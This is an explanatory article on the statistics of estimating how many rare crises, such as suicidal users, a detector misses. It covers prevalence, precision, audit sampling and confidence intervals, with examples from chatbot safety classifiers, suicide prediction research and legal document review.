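# Estimating how many rare crises a detector misses when few cases have been checked

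## What a miss rate is and why it is hard to observe

Chatbot companies, social platforms and clinics use detectors to find people who may be suicidal and children whom an adult may be grooming for abuse. A detector is any procedure that sorts cases into flagged and unflagged, such as a classifier that scores text, a language model, a questionnaire or review by a human moderator. A case may be a message, a conversation or a person. The miss rate is the share of real crises that the detector does not flag.

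Staff can check the flags by reading them. The misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among a vast number of harmless cases that nobody reads. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

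### The two-by-two table

Suppose a platform runs a detector over 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are real crises. The detector flags 80% of the crises and 0.5% of the harmless conversations. Each conversation falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a crisis and whether the detector flags it.

| | Real crisis | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 found | 4,995 false alarms | 5,795 |
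| Unflagged | 200 missed | 994,005 correctly left alone | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The rows record what the detector did. The columns record the ground truth, which is whether a conversation is a crisis, however a detector or reviewer classifies it. Nobody can look up the ground truth, so investigators use a reference standard, the best available procedure for deciding it, such as a clinician's interview or a panel's reading. A reference standard can be wrong, but we will assume for now that it never is. Each basic rate is then one number in the table divided by another.

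| Rate | Other names | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Base rate | Share of all cases that are real crises | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | Recall | Share of real crises that the detector flags | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Miss rate | False-negative rate | Share of real crises that the detector does not flag | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Specificity | | Share of harmless cases left unflagged | 994,005 / 999,000 = 99.5% |
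| Precision | Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are real crises | 800 / 5,795 = 13.8% |
| False omission rate | | Share of unflagged cases that are real crises | 200 / 994,205 = 0.02% |

Precision is low despite the high specificity because harmless conversations outnumber crises 999 to 1. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the detector sorts correctly, is nearly useless for this purpose. A detector that flagged nothing would miss every crisis and still be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the detector in the example.

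### Two rates for the same 200 misses

The miss rate is 20% and the false omission rate is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, yet both describe the same 200 conversations. The miss rate divides them by the 1,000 crises, the false omission rate by the 994,205 unflagged conversations. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity:

miss rate = 1 − *s*

false omission rate = (1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)]

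When crises are rare and specificity is high, the denominator of that fraction is close to 1 (0.994 in the example), so the false omission rate is roughly the miss rate multiplied by the prevalence. If the prevalence is tiny, the false omission rate is tiny too, however bad the detector is. Even the detector that flags nothing has a false omission rate of only 0.1%, so its owner could truthfully say that 99.9% of unflagged conversations are harmless. That figure might reassure someone worried about one particular unflagged conversation, but the miss rate is what matters for a person in crisis.

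Real data show the same gap. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. If we treat expressed suicidal thoughts as the detector and each person as a case, the detector flagged 2,082 of the people who died and missed 3,729. It also raised 125,034 false alarms and correctly left 4,538,458 people unflagged. Pooled across studies, sensitivity was 41%, so the detector missed about 60% of those who died. Yet only about 0.08% of the people who had not expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide, roughly 1 in 1,200. The 0.08% is a rough figure because many of the studies were case-control designs, in which researchers choose how many survivors to include, and because two very large studies supplied over 90% of the people. Depending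 on which of the two percentages they used, a clinician could conclude that a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts is reassuring or that it never is.

Lawyers who search large document collections face a similar problem. They can review an "elusion" sample, which is drawn from the documents that the search set aside, but ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that reviewing that sample alone can lead them to overestimate recall.

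### What the flags leave open

A platform that reads all its flags can fill in the top row of the table, but it doesn't learn how the bottom row divides between missed crises and non-crises. If the detector had missed 800 crises instead of 200, its miss rate would be 50%, and if it had missed 3,200, the rate would be 80%. In all three cases the platform would see the same 5,795 flags, 800 confirmed crises and precision of 13.8%.

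Estimating the miss rate therefore requires reading unflagged cases or finding a substitute for reading them. An audit sample is a set of unflagged cases that investigators draw by a known chance procedure and check against the reference standard. Suppose reviewers check every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, and find 800 crises among the flagged conversations and about 20 in the audit sample. Each miss in the sample stands for ten, so the detector missed about 200 crises and its sensitivity is about 80%. Dividing 800 by 820 would wrongly give 98%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when reviewers check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones and the analysis ignores the difference. Correcting it is simple here, but reviewers would have to read more than 99,000 unflagged conversations to check a tenth of them.

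### Messages, conversations and people

The figures above count conversations, but the same detector has different miss rates when we count messages or people. If a person in crisis sends ten messages that show it, and the detector has a 30% chance of flagging each one independently, the miss rate per message is 70%. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, so the miss rate per person is under 3%. Assuming independence likely makes that rate too low, because someone who writes obliquely probably does so in every message, and the detector may then miss all ten.

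Whether a detector missed a case can depend on whether a case is a single image or a person. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, but scored the last image he uploaded, on the day he died, at 0% for self-harm risk. By this account, the system missed the image even though it had already detected the person hundreds of times. The number of flagged messages also depends on the score threshold. Of the 377, the parents say 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%.

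Published prevalence figures have the same ambiguity. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The two estimates use different units and different definitions of a crisis, so neither can be used to check the other.

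### What counts as a crisis

A crisis might mean a passing thought of suicide, a plan, a stated intent or a later attempt. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 crises in the example involve a plan or stated intent, and the detector flags 285 of them. The other 700 involve passing thoughts, and the detector flags 515 of those. Its miss rate is 5% for plans and intent, 26% for passing thoughts and 20% overall. A company could accurately report a miss rate of 5% or 20%, depending on whether it counted passing thoughts as crises.

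Some researchers grade suicide risk instead of using a single cutoff. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of simulated conversations, assigned each artificial user one of four risk levels (none, low, high or immediate) and separately set how openly that user would disclose it. Researchers can then test whether a chatbot misses users because their risk is mild or because they disclose little. Such grades do seem to reflect real differences in risk. In the data that McHugh and colleagues pooled, people with suicide plans had about 8.5 times the odds of later suicide of people without them, while people with a wish to die had about 3 times the odds of people without one. However, only four studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die.

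Defining the crisis by a later attempt or death turns detection into prediction. The cohort studies in that meta-analysis followed people for 9.1 years on average, and suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods. Many of the people whom the question "missed" may have had no such thoughts when asked, but their deaths still lower the measured sensitivity. A 60% miss rate for future suicide is therefore weak evidence of how often a detector overlooks someone who is currently suicidal.

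Other studies choose a definition of crisis for convenience. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a crisis is a post in SuicideWatch, an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The detector missed 5 of 50 such posts, a miss rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 4% to 21%). Posts from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder counted as safe, although some contained distressing material, and the researchers partly attribute the detector's false-alarm rate of about 23% to those labels. Strictly, the 10% measures how well the detector can tell which forum a post came from, which is related to suicide risk but not the same. Some posts in the "safe" forums may also be crises, and these count as false alarms if the detector flags them and as successes if it doesn't.

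### Noticing and helping

A detection miss occurs when the detector does not flag a real crisis. A failed response occurs when a person in crisis gets no adequate help, which can happen even if the detector flagged the crisis. A person can also get adequate help despite a detection miss.

The parents in the Raine case describe a failure to respond after many successful detections. They allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations, and Fortune (2025) summarized their account as saying that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI disputes this account. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts could be accurate, but neither is a miss rate. Families suing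 OpenAI over deaths were still arguing in a San Francisco courtroom at the start of December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in 20,000 randomly drawn real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Ash has a safety classifier that runs separately from the chatbot. The researchers also had a language model label the conversations in place of a human reviewer (a language-model judge), and sent clinicians those that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of them. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, but in the other 3 the user received none.

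The classifier had 80 known misses, and the whole system had 3 known failed responses. The judge and the classifier both flagged another 456 conversations. If all of those were real crises and the judge overlooked no others, the classifier missed about 15% of crises (80 of 536) and the system left about 0.6% without resources (3 of 536). Stamatis and colleagues report the second figure as 0.38% because they divide by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which clinicians found no crisis.

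They also had clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random, whether or not they had been flagged. Six contained a crisis, and the chatbot had offered resources in all six. From this they calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.50% on what they call the false-negative rate. A 95% upper bound is calculated to lie above the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The false-negative rate here is a share of all conversations, not of crises. Only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a crisis, so a failure rate of 0.50% across all conversations would mean that the chatbot offered no resources in half of the crises. The judge also caught all six crises, and the researchers give an interval of 54% to 100% for its sensitivity. The same interval applies to the chatbot's responses, which also succeeded in six cases out of six. The researchers acknowledge that their bound is not an estimate of recall.

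Companies may also promise more than one kind of help. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, checked separately whether ChatGPT alerted a linked parent and whether it referred the teenager to crisis support, and found failures of both kinds. Even a referral may be a poor measure of help, since Stamatis and colleagues point out that hotline text is not the same as appropriate clinical engagement, for instance when someone is talking about suicidal feelings from years ago.

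### Why ground truth is scarce

Intent is private, and people disguise it. One Ash user had explained a personal code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, though the chatbot interpreted them correctly. A reviewer who saw only those later messages would probably have missed the risk too.

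Harm surfaces late, or where the platform cannot see it. Raine's parents say they learned of ChatGPT's role only because they searched his devices after his death. The absence of harm is also weak evidence that a person was safe. In the cohort studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, fewer than 2% of people who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide during follow-up, but that does not mean the rest were never in danger.

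Expert reading takes a lot of time. In the running example, a reviewer reads about 5,000 unflagged conversations, on average, for each miss found. At five minutes each, that is over 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and a second reader doubles it. Reviewer time also limited the Ash audit, even though a judge narrowed the search. At first, two psychologists read every conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of four runs and the classifier did not flag. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so for the second batch the researchers required the judge to flag a conversation in three runs out of four.

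The messages are also confidential. The Ash sample covered only users who had agreed to share data for research, and they may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product. The researchers have rightly not published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot count the misses themselves.

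## How low prevalence drags down precision

Precision is the easiest rate to obtain because a platform only has to read the cases it flags. In the running example, precision is just 13.8%, mainly because crises are rare. Bayes' rule shows how much their rarity lowers it.

### The Bayes calculation

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a detector flags a crisis into the chance that a flagged case is a crisis. With *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, as before:

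precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Flagged crises make up *sp* of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). In the example, these shares are 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.004995, so precision is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.004995), or 13.8%.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is a crisis by *s* / (1 − *c*), which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.005 = 160. Because the odds start at only 1:999, a flag raises them to just 160:999, or about 1 to 6.

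The next table applies the same detector to a million conversations at four levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Crises found | False alarms | Precision | Crises missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 4,500 | 94.7% | 20,000 | 20% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 61.8% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% | 200 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 20 | 20% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row, but the number of crises found falls tenfold from each row to the next. To keep precision at 61.8% when prevalence drops from 1% to 0.1%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.05% without losing any sensitivity.

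For the same reason, precision measured on a balanced test set means little. If half the test conversations were crises, the example detector would have a precision of 99.4%. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn that case-control studies often have this flaw, because the researchers choose how many cases to include. One study in their review covered 390 emergency patients in France, a quarter of whom were self-harm cases, and had a precision of 97%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of just under 50%.

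### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for suicide risk, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, are close to the 0.1% row. Its estimates for possible signs of psychosis or mania were lower, at 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The example detector's precision would be about 19% if it sorted users at a prevalence of 0.15%, and about 7% if it sorted messages at 0.05%. These precision figures are only illustrations, since OpenAI published no sensitivity, specificity or precision for its own detectors.

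In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% estimate, multiplying it by OpenAI's count of 900 million users to get about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI had cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed.

OpenAI also acknowledged a trade-off between precision and recall (sensitivity), writing that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Low prevalence also makes small differences in measurement matter more. In the running example, the detector flags 0.58% of conversations, so treating that share as the prevalence would overstate it almost sixfold. If specificity slipped from 99.5% to 99.4%, the detector would raise another 999 false alarms, about as many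 as there are real crises. Partly because real crises are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations.

### The dispute over predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have argued about low precision for decades, mostly over tools that predict which patients will die by suicide. In 1983 Alex Pokorny published a study of 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He classed 803 of them as high-risk, and 30 of those died by suicide within five years, a precision of 3.7%. Another 37 suicides were among the 3,997 men he classed as lower-risk, so the method missed 55% of the men who died by suicide. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) point out in *Pokorny's complaint* that a far more sophisticated US Army model did little better three decades later. In its high-risk group, 1.3% died by suicide within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, and nearly half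 of the suicides were in the low-risk group.

Reviews of suicide prediction models have also found low precision. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, describe a review of 17 models, most of which had a precision below 1% for suicide deaths. Spittal and colleagues pooled results from 53 studies of machine-learning models. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, the models had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and a specificity of 95%, which gave a precision of 6% at a prevalence of 0.7%. Spittal and colleagues concluded that such models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment.

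Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) argue in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that rare outcomes cause two problems. Researchers need very large studies to build a model, and even with such studies, the model's precision will probably look poor. At a prevalence of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a precision of 10%, 33 to reach 25% and 99 to reach 50%. Spittal and colleagues found average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. More data would make those estimates more certain but would not raise them much.

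Shortening the time window lowers precision. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modeled a tool with 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. For each suicide it correctly predicted, the tool would raise about 77 false alarms over a year and about 660 over a week. They assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every time scale, which may not be true. The weekly figure also counts a patient who dies three months later as a false alarm, although a clinician would hardly consider that warning a mistake.

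These results concern predicting future deaths, so they don't carry over directly to detecting a current crisis. Detecting a current crisis should be easier, and current suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide deaths. The example detector's likelihood ratio of 160 would be extraordinary for a forecast but may be achievable for recognizing an explicit statement of intent.

Defenders of prediction reply that low precision is tolerable if the response to a flag is cheap and kind. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, accept that false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore alerts, but argue that nobody can judge a model's precision without knowing what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a correct flag does *B* units of good and a false alarm does *C* units of harm. Acting on the flags does more good than harm when precision is above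 *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *B* is 100 times *C*, a precision of 1% is enough.

Ross and colleagues quantified this argument in dollars by simulating US primary care patients. They counted a program as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

| Response to a flag | Yearly health care cost per person | Precision needed for attempts | Precision needed for deaths |
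|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | $1,088 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At a precision of 0.07%, clinics would call about 1,400 people for each one who would otherwise die by suicide. The calls would be cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17% if specificity were 95%. A program can therefore be cost-effective while its detector misses 83% of the people it is meant to find, so cost-effectiveness is not evidence that a detector misses few people.

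Nielssen and colleagues reply that all patients should get a good standard of care, and that there is no reason to limit an effective, harmless response to those at high risk. Everyone in psychiatric care has a much higher risk of suicide than the general public, and many of those who die will have been in the low-risk group. This argument is strong for a psychiatric ward but weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, where 999 of every 1,000 conversations may be harmless and most users have no raised risk. Showing a hotline number in every conversation would probably teach people to ignore it.

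False alarms are also harder to justify when the response is harsher. Teismann and colleagues note that a high-risk label can lead clinicians to postpone trauma treatment or restrict a patient's freedom of movement. If a platform's flag is wrong, calling the police could do far more harm than sending a hotline message. There is little direct evidence on whether acting on predictions helps. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who favor better prediction models, knew of no study that had tested whether using one improved patients' outcomes. Fazel also helped develop OxSATS, one of the tools in dispute.

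### How review capacity creates misses

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses real crises with low scores. The choice often depends on how much time reviewers have.

At five minutes each, the 5,795 flags in the running example would take one reviewer about 12 working weeks. Suppose the reviewers have time to read only 2,000. The platform raises the threshold until the detector flags 0.15% of harmless conversations, or about 1,500, and 50% of crises, or 500. This raises precision from 14% to 25%, but it also raises the miss rate from 20% to 50%, so anyone who watched only precision would think the detector had improved.

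Researchers evaluating suicide prediction models often set thresholds based on how many patients can receive care. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025), for example, reports how many suicides a model would predict if a hospital could offer intensive follow-up to a fixed share of patients.

| Patients flagged | Suicides within 180 days caught | Suicides missed | Precision |
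|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 45% | 55% | 1.6% |
| Top 10% | 79% | 21% | 1.4% |
| Top 20% | 91% | 9% | 0.8% |

The model is the same in every row. A hospital with four times the staff could cut the miss rate from 55% to 9%, but precision would halve. When a study reported results at several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used those for the top 5%, because that threshold is common in this field. They warn that such a high threshold is likely to miss more cases than it detects.

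The Ash researchers faced the same pressure when they made their language-model judge stricter because psychologists could not keep up with its false alarms. The judge was part of the audit, so making it stricter could also hide some of the classifier's misses.

On a platform with 900 million weekly users and a prevalence of 0.15%, the example detector would flag about 1.1 million people in crisis and 4.5 million others every week. Spending five minutes on each flagged user would take about 11,600 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

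A team with a backlog can raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more crises, or leave some flags unread, which adds failed responses that the miss rate doesn't count. A backlog is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has raised its thresholds, and it would be a serious problem even if the detector missed nothing.

A platform can avoid part of this conflict by using more than one threshold. It might show a hotline number at a low score and send only high-scoring conversations to a human. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that the right threshold depends on the response and the people involved. Each threshold has its own miss rate, so a published miss rate is hard to interpret unless the company states which threshold it used.

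### Rarity and sensitivity

Low prevalence lowers precision because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged conversations. It does not by itself change sensitivity, which depends only on how the detector classifies real crises. This is why the miss rate was 20% in every row of the first table.

Sensitivity can still differ between a group where crises are common and one where they are rare if the crises themselves differ. People in a psychiatric emergency department, for example, may describe their intentions more openly than people chatting about homework. Measured sensitivity also depends on how researchers select participants. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 82% in case-control studies but only 46% in studies that followed a group of patients over time. The gap probably reflects whom the researchers chose to compare rather than prevalence.

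The rarer crises are, the more cases investigators must check to measure a detector's sensitivity. Suppose they want 100 real crises to test it on. If they draw cases at random, they must check about 1,000 at a prevalence of 10%, 100,000 at 0.1% and a million at 0.01%. Even with 100 crises, the estimate is not very precise. If the detector flags 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%.

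People who build prediction models have the same difficulty. Fanshawe and Fazel give the example of a single risk factor that doubles the chance of an outcome from 1% to 2%. To have a 90% chance of detecting this effect, researchers need over 5,000 people if half of them have the risk factor, and over 14,000 if a tenth do. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcomes per risk factor. Fanshawe and Fazel cite one study that examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 suicide events. Under that rule, it needed nearly 30,000 events.

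### Why the easy figures reveal so little about misses

Companies and researchers often report precision, overall accuracy or negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless (one minus the false omission rate). In *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations*, Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2023) applied one model at five thresholds to 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behavior. Their results are a good test of how informative these measures are, and the rates below are calculated from their counts.

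| People flagged | Found | Missed | Miss rate | Precision | Negative predictive value | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 1 | 51 | 98% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 387 | 12 | 40 | 77% | 3.1% | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 770 | 19 | 33 | 63% | 2.5% | 99.5% | 89.6% |
| 1,535 | 33 | 19 | 37% | 2.1% | 99.7% | 79.9% |
| 3,961 | 47 | 5 | 10% | 1.2% | 99.9% | 48.2% |

Precision is almost the same in the top and bottom rows, although the model missed 98% of the cases in one and 10% in the other. Negative predictive value stays above 99% in every row because cases are so rare.

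Overall accuracy is misleading here because it falls as the model finds more of the people at risk. As in the running example, a model that flagged nobody would have the highest accuracy, at 99.3%. High accuracy is common in this field for the same reason. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* (2024) describes a review in which most suicide models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but 1% or less of the deaths they predicted occurred.

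Precision does yield the miss rate if we also know the number of flags and the prevalence:

sensitivity = (precision × number of flags) / (prevalence × number of cases)

In the running example, multiplying precision by the number of flags gives 800 confirmed crises. A prevalence of 0.1% implies 1,000 crises in total, so sensitivity is 80%. If the true prevalence were 0.2%, there would be 2,000 crises and sensitivity would be only 40%. An error in the prevalence estimate therefore causes an error in the sensitivity estimate. The prevalence estimate must also come from a source other than the detector's confirmed flags. If the platform counted only those 800 crises, it would estimate prevalence at 0.08% and sensitivity at 100%, however many crises the detector had missed.

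## Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The most direct way to find out how many crises a detector missed is to read a random sample of the cases it left unflagged. The sample estimates how common crises are among those cases, so this method needs no outside estimate of prevalence. The arithmetic is easy, but a sample small enough to read will often contain no crises, and finding none is only weak evidence that the detector missed few.

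### The audit step by step

Suppose the platform in the running example has read all 5,795 flagged conversations and confirmed 800 crises. To estimate how many crises lie among the other 994,205 conversations, its auditors would do the following:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a crisis, which period the audit covers and which detector threshold it tests.
2. Draw unflagged conversations by lot, so that each has the same chance of selection. Conversations that users complained about don't qualify.
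3. Have reviewers label each conversation without knowing what the detector did. Reviewers who know that the detector passed everything in the pile may expect to find nothing, so the auditors can mix in some flagged conversations.
4. Divide the number of crises in the audit sample by the sample size. This estimates the false omission rate.
5. Multiply that rate by the total number of unflagged conversations to estimate how many crises the detector missed.
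6. Add the confirmed detections to get the estimated total number of crises, then divide the confirmed detections by that total.

If *D* is the number of confirmed detections, *U* the number of unflagged conversations, *n* the size of the audit sample and *m* the number of crises in it, then:

estimated sensitivity = *D* / (*D* + *U* × *m* / *n*)

Suppose the auditors read 20,000 unflagged conversations and find 4 crises. The estimated false omission rate is 0.02%, which implies about 199 missed crises. Estimated sensitivity is then 800 / 999, or 80%. Each crisis in the sample represents about 50 among all unflagged conversations, so the estimate depends heavily on a few judgments. If the auditors had also labeled one borderline conversation a crisis, estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 76%.

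Reviewers must apply the same definition of a crisis to flagged and unflagged conversations. If they confirm flagged ones leniently but require an explicit plan before labeling an unflagged one a crisis, the formula will make the detector look better than it is.

### When the sample contains no misses

Medical researchers often have to interpret a count of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to unmonitored beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but seeing no arrests in 100 patients does not prove that it is zero.

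When a random sample of unflagged conversations contains no crises, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the share that are crises. If that share is *f*, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* unless the sample is small. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no crises would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. For the hospital, the bound is 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

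The next table converts the bound into sensitivity for the running example. The last column gives the chance that the sample would contain no crises if the detector had missed 200.

| Clean sample of | Upper bound on false omission rate | Missed crises, at most | Sensitivity, at least | Chance of a clean sample at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 4,971 | 14% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 597 | 57% | 37% |
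| 15,000 | 0.02% | 199 | 80% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 89% | 0.2% |

A company that found no misses in 600 unflagged conversations could truthfully say, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.5% of unflagged conversations are harmless. It could also describe the same result by saying that its detector catches at least 14% of crises. A sample of 600 is so small that even if the detector flagged nothing, leaving all 1,000 crises among the unflagged conversations, the sample would contain no crises 55% of the time.

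Finding no crises in a larger sample gives a stronger guarantee but is less likely to happen, even with a good detector. Finding none in 15,000 unflagged cases would show that sensitivity is at least 80%, but if the detector had found 800 crises and missed 42, a sensitivity of 95%, this would happen only about half the time.

The bound also assumes that the reviewers would have recognized any crisis in the sample. When a drug trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

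### Exact intervals and sample size

When the audit sample contains misses, auditors can calculate an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the one observed would be equally rare. For 4 misses in 20,000, the interval for the false omission rate runs from about 0.005% to 0.051%, which corresponds to 54 to 509 missed crises and a sensitivity of 94% to 61%.

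For a clean sample, this two-sided interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, while the rule of three allows 5%. Researchers call both 95% limits. The difference is minor for a sample of 600 (0.61% against 0.50%), but comparing one company's figure with another's requires knowing which limit each used.

Small samples also make the estimate change in large steps. In a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, finding no misses gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%, one miss gives 80%, two give 67% and three give 57%, so an estimate of 90% is impossible.

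The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of misses the auditors find, *m*. If sensitivity is *s*, its standard error is roughly *s*(1 − *s*) / √*m*. In the running example, an audit that found 10 misses in about 50,000 conversations would give an interval of roughly 69% to 89%. Narrowing it to 75% to 85% would take about 40 misses, which would mean reading about 200,000 conversations. At five minutes each, the smaller audit would take one full-time reviewer about two years and the larger one about eight. Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. They also need to read fewer conversations where crises are more common. At a prevalence of 1%, they would find about 10 misses in 5,000 unflagged conversations.

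### What lawyers learned about recall

Lawyers who must hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit use software to search millions of documents, and then must show that the software found most of the relevant ones. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) uses simulations to compare nine ways of calculating a confidence interval for recall (sensitivity).

The simple estimate of recall tends to be too high when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieved 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so true recall was 25%. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimate averaged 31%. Many of the unretrieved samples contained few or no relevant documents, and a sample with none gives an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have a perverse incentive to read fewer documents. A company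 auditing its own crisis detector has the same incentive if it publishes only the estimate.

The usual textbook interval for recall, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, is unreliable here. If a sample of unflagged cases contains no misses, the formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. In a 2009 evaluation of legal searches, it gave one team an upper limit of 107%. Across Webber's simulated legal searches, 95% intervals of this type contained the true recall only 86% of the time.

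Webber recommends a method whose intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. It calculates how probable each possible number of relevant documents is, given the sample, both among the documents the search retrieved and among those it didn't. Using these probabilities, it then draws one number at random for each group, calculates the resulting recall, repeats this 40,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The intervals were wide, averaging 28 percentage points in the simulated legal searches. Relevant documents made up between 0.3% and 11.5% of those collections, so they were more common than crises are in the running example.

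Webber also found that intervals are usually narrowest when most of the sampled documents are unretrieved. A sample of about 20% retrieved and 80% unretrieved documents worked well in the simulations, though it leaves precision less certain. A platform that already reads every flagged conversation can draw its whole audit sample from unflagged ones.

Webber's method requires a prior, an assumption made before looking at the sample about how common relevant documents are. The prior hardly matters with a large sample unless the sample contains no misses, in which case it matters a lot. For a clean sample of 5,000 in the running example, a prior meant to be neutral, which treats every false omission rate as equally likely, gives about the same lower limit on sensitivity as the rule of three, 57%. Webber's preferred prior, also meant to be neutral, gives more weight to very low rates and raises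 the limit to about 68%.

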